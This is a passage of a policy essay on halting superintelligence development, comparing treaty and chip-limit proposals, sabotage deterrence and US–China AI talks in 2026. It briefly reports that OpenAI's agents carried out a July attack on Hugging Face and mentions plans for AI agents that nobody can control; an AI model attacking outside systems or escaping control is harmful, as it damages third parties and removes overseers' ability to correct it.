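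The 2025 draft also assumes that no existing model can cause a catastrophe. Because OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, a treaty signed now might also need rules on who may run the strongest models. The draft mostly leaves such rules out.

Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler agreement that would stop the production of new AI chips. Rival states could check compliance without entering a data centre, since advanced chip factories are huge, expensive and few. But it would leave every existing chip running, so its effect depends on how early it starts. In 2025 they cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

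### Four ways to handle the rivalry

MIRI's researchers have also compared a halt with three other courses that governments might take: a US national project, light regulation, and limits that states enforce by threatening sabotage. They favour the halt, which is the only one of the four designed to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. Governments would not have to agree about which danger matters most, since one may fear losing control of AI while another fears mass unemployment or a rival's military power. The halt's great weakness is that it must work almost everywhere, for a long time, among governments that distrust each other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between the risk that a hidden project succeeds and the risk of abandoning the halt to build superintelligence themselves.

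In a US national project, the government would take control of frontier development and try to reach superintelligence first. The best argument for this is that it doesn't require trusting China. A single project could have military-grade security and no domestic competitors, and if it were well ahead, it could slow down near the danger point. But the lead may be too short for that. If China is six months behind, the project has six months to solve safety problems that may take years, and less if Chinese spying narrows the gap. China would also have reason to see the project as a bid for permanent dominance, and might speed up its own development or attack the project.

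Light regulation would leave development to companies, with modest rules on testing and disclosure. It would keep the benefits of AI coming and avoid giving governments new surveillance powers that they might never give up. If superintelligence is decades away, or fairly easy to control, this course probably has the fewest drawbacks. If superintelligence is near and dangerous, the decision to stop would still rest with companies that would lose money by stopping. American policy is closest to this course, and its main federal commitment is the voluntary White House Accord.

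The fourth course builds on a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to a destabilising level of AI, for example by a cyberattack on its data centres. The attraction of this approach is that it requires no signed agreement. States already spy on each other and can attack computer systems, and a government that knows its project would be attacked has less reason to start it.

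For the threat of sabotage to work, each state still has to recognise when the other is getting dangerously close to superintelligence. A state that attacks too soon may start a war over a harmless project, and one that waits too long may face a superintelligence. Sabotage must also do more damage than the rival can repair between attacks. Suppose a project is 12 months from its goal, each attack sets it back by 6 months, and the attacker needs 9 months to find and strike it each time. The project reaches its goal after 18 months, so the attacks have delayed it by 6 months but not prevented it. A state that expects attacks will also spread out or bury its data centres, which makes them harder to inspect if the two sides later want a treaty.

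The courses can also be combined. The draft treaty's halt relies on the possibility of disrupting a violator's project, but agreed limits and inspectors would reduce states' need to guess when to act. Light regulation can include a chip register, which would shorten the preparation for any later halt. A national project is harder to combine with a halt, because it gives the rival the strongest reason to think that promises of restraint are a trick.

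### Concentration of power

Besides the difficulty of verification, Carlsmith sees other barriers to restraint between states, such as governments dismissing the danger or assuming that their rivals will cheat. He doubts that states could sustain restraint for the decades that the halt proposed in the draft might take.

He also worries that restraint would concentrate power. To enforce a halt, governments need to know where powerful chips are, what they are used for and what AI researchers are working on. An authoritarian government could use the same knowledge against its opponents. The draft lets the technical body approve training runs above the limit for purposes it considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. The two governments could therefore agree on exceptions that suit them both, and countries outside the Council would have no vote.

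Scher and colleagues accept that people could misuse the treaty's powers, but argue that the present course is worse. They say that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some nuclear research secret. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow powers, openness about how officials use them, and control by several countries. Barnett and colleagues add that governments would need more invasive measures if they waited until dangerous AI was in use.

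This reply is convincing only to someone who already thinks that superintelligence may arrive soon. To anyone who doubts that, a halt means a definite increase in state power in return for protection against something that may never happen. A register of large data centres is a modest intrusion, but as a halt goes on and algorithms improve, officials have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. An agreement that expired after a few years unless its members renewed it would limit the intrusion, though each renewal would also give members a chance to leave.

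### Where governments stand

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has proposed anything like the draft. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said that it needed watching. That same week, according to Mint, Fox News reported him as saying that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted regulations. The two remarks are compatible if he meant national rules, but he did not say which rules he meant. Some American politicians want to go much further, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

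The two governments have begun to talk, however. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House named the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. It said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

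A Chinese spokesman quoted in Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. A central UN role is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global regulation. Accounts also differ on when the dialogue began. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held the first one during trade talks in September, while Yeni Safak, citing the US administration, described the November meeting as the first.

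The disagreement over names would matter more in a treaty, which has to define what its members may not build, than in an incident channel, which can start with much less agreement. But when the US and Chinese governments announced their channel, they gave no starting date and did not say which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

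In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo also said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. A government can't warn another about an incident that its companies haven't noticed or reported, and OpenAI was slow to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

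US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in AI talks with China, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He had earlier mentioned plans for responding to AI agents that nobody can control, and for keeping cyber and biological weapons from non-state groups. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared tests would help both governments recognise danger, even if they never agreed on a halt.

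Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Neither government put this in a written statement. China's account of the meeting said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific military limits, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve every attack or only the operation as a whole. The understanding is broader than the one President Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. However, it restricts only how armies use AI and does not limit how capable anyone may make it.

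Bessent said the rivalry would continue. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. China threatened countermeasures.

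Chip controls of this kind may slow a rival, but they make a later treaty harder to verify. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to track chips from a separate Chinese supply chain as well as those from Taiwan. A country under export controls also has more reason to hide its chips.

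Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House security official, thought the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. He said China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up. He still saw the dialogue as a way to build confidence. Scher and colleagues think a halt would have to develop in stages, beginning with confidence-building and openness, as arms control treaties often have. An incident channel could be such a first stage, although neither government has said it is meant to lead to limits on AI.

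China and the United States confirmed that the next round of their AI talks would be on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is not clear whether the meeting went ahead. The preparations ran through the same channel as the trade negotiations, so a trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
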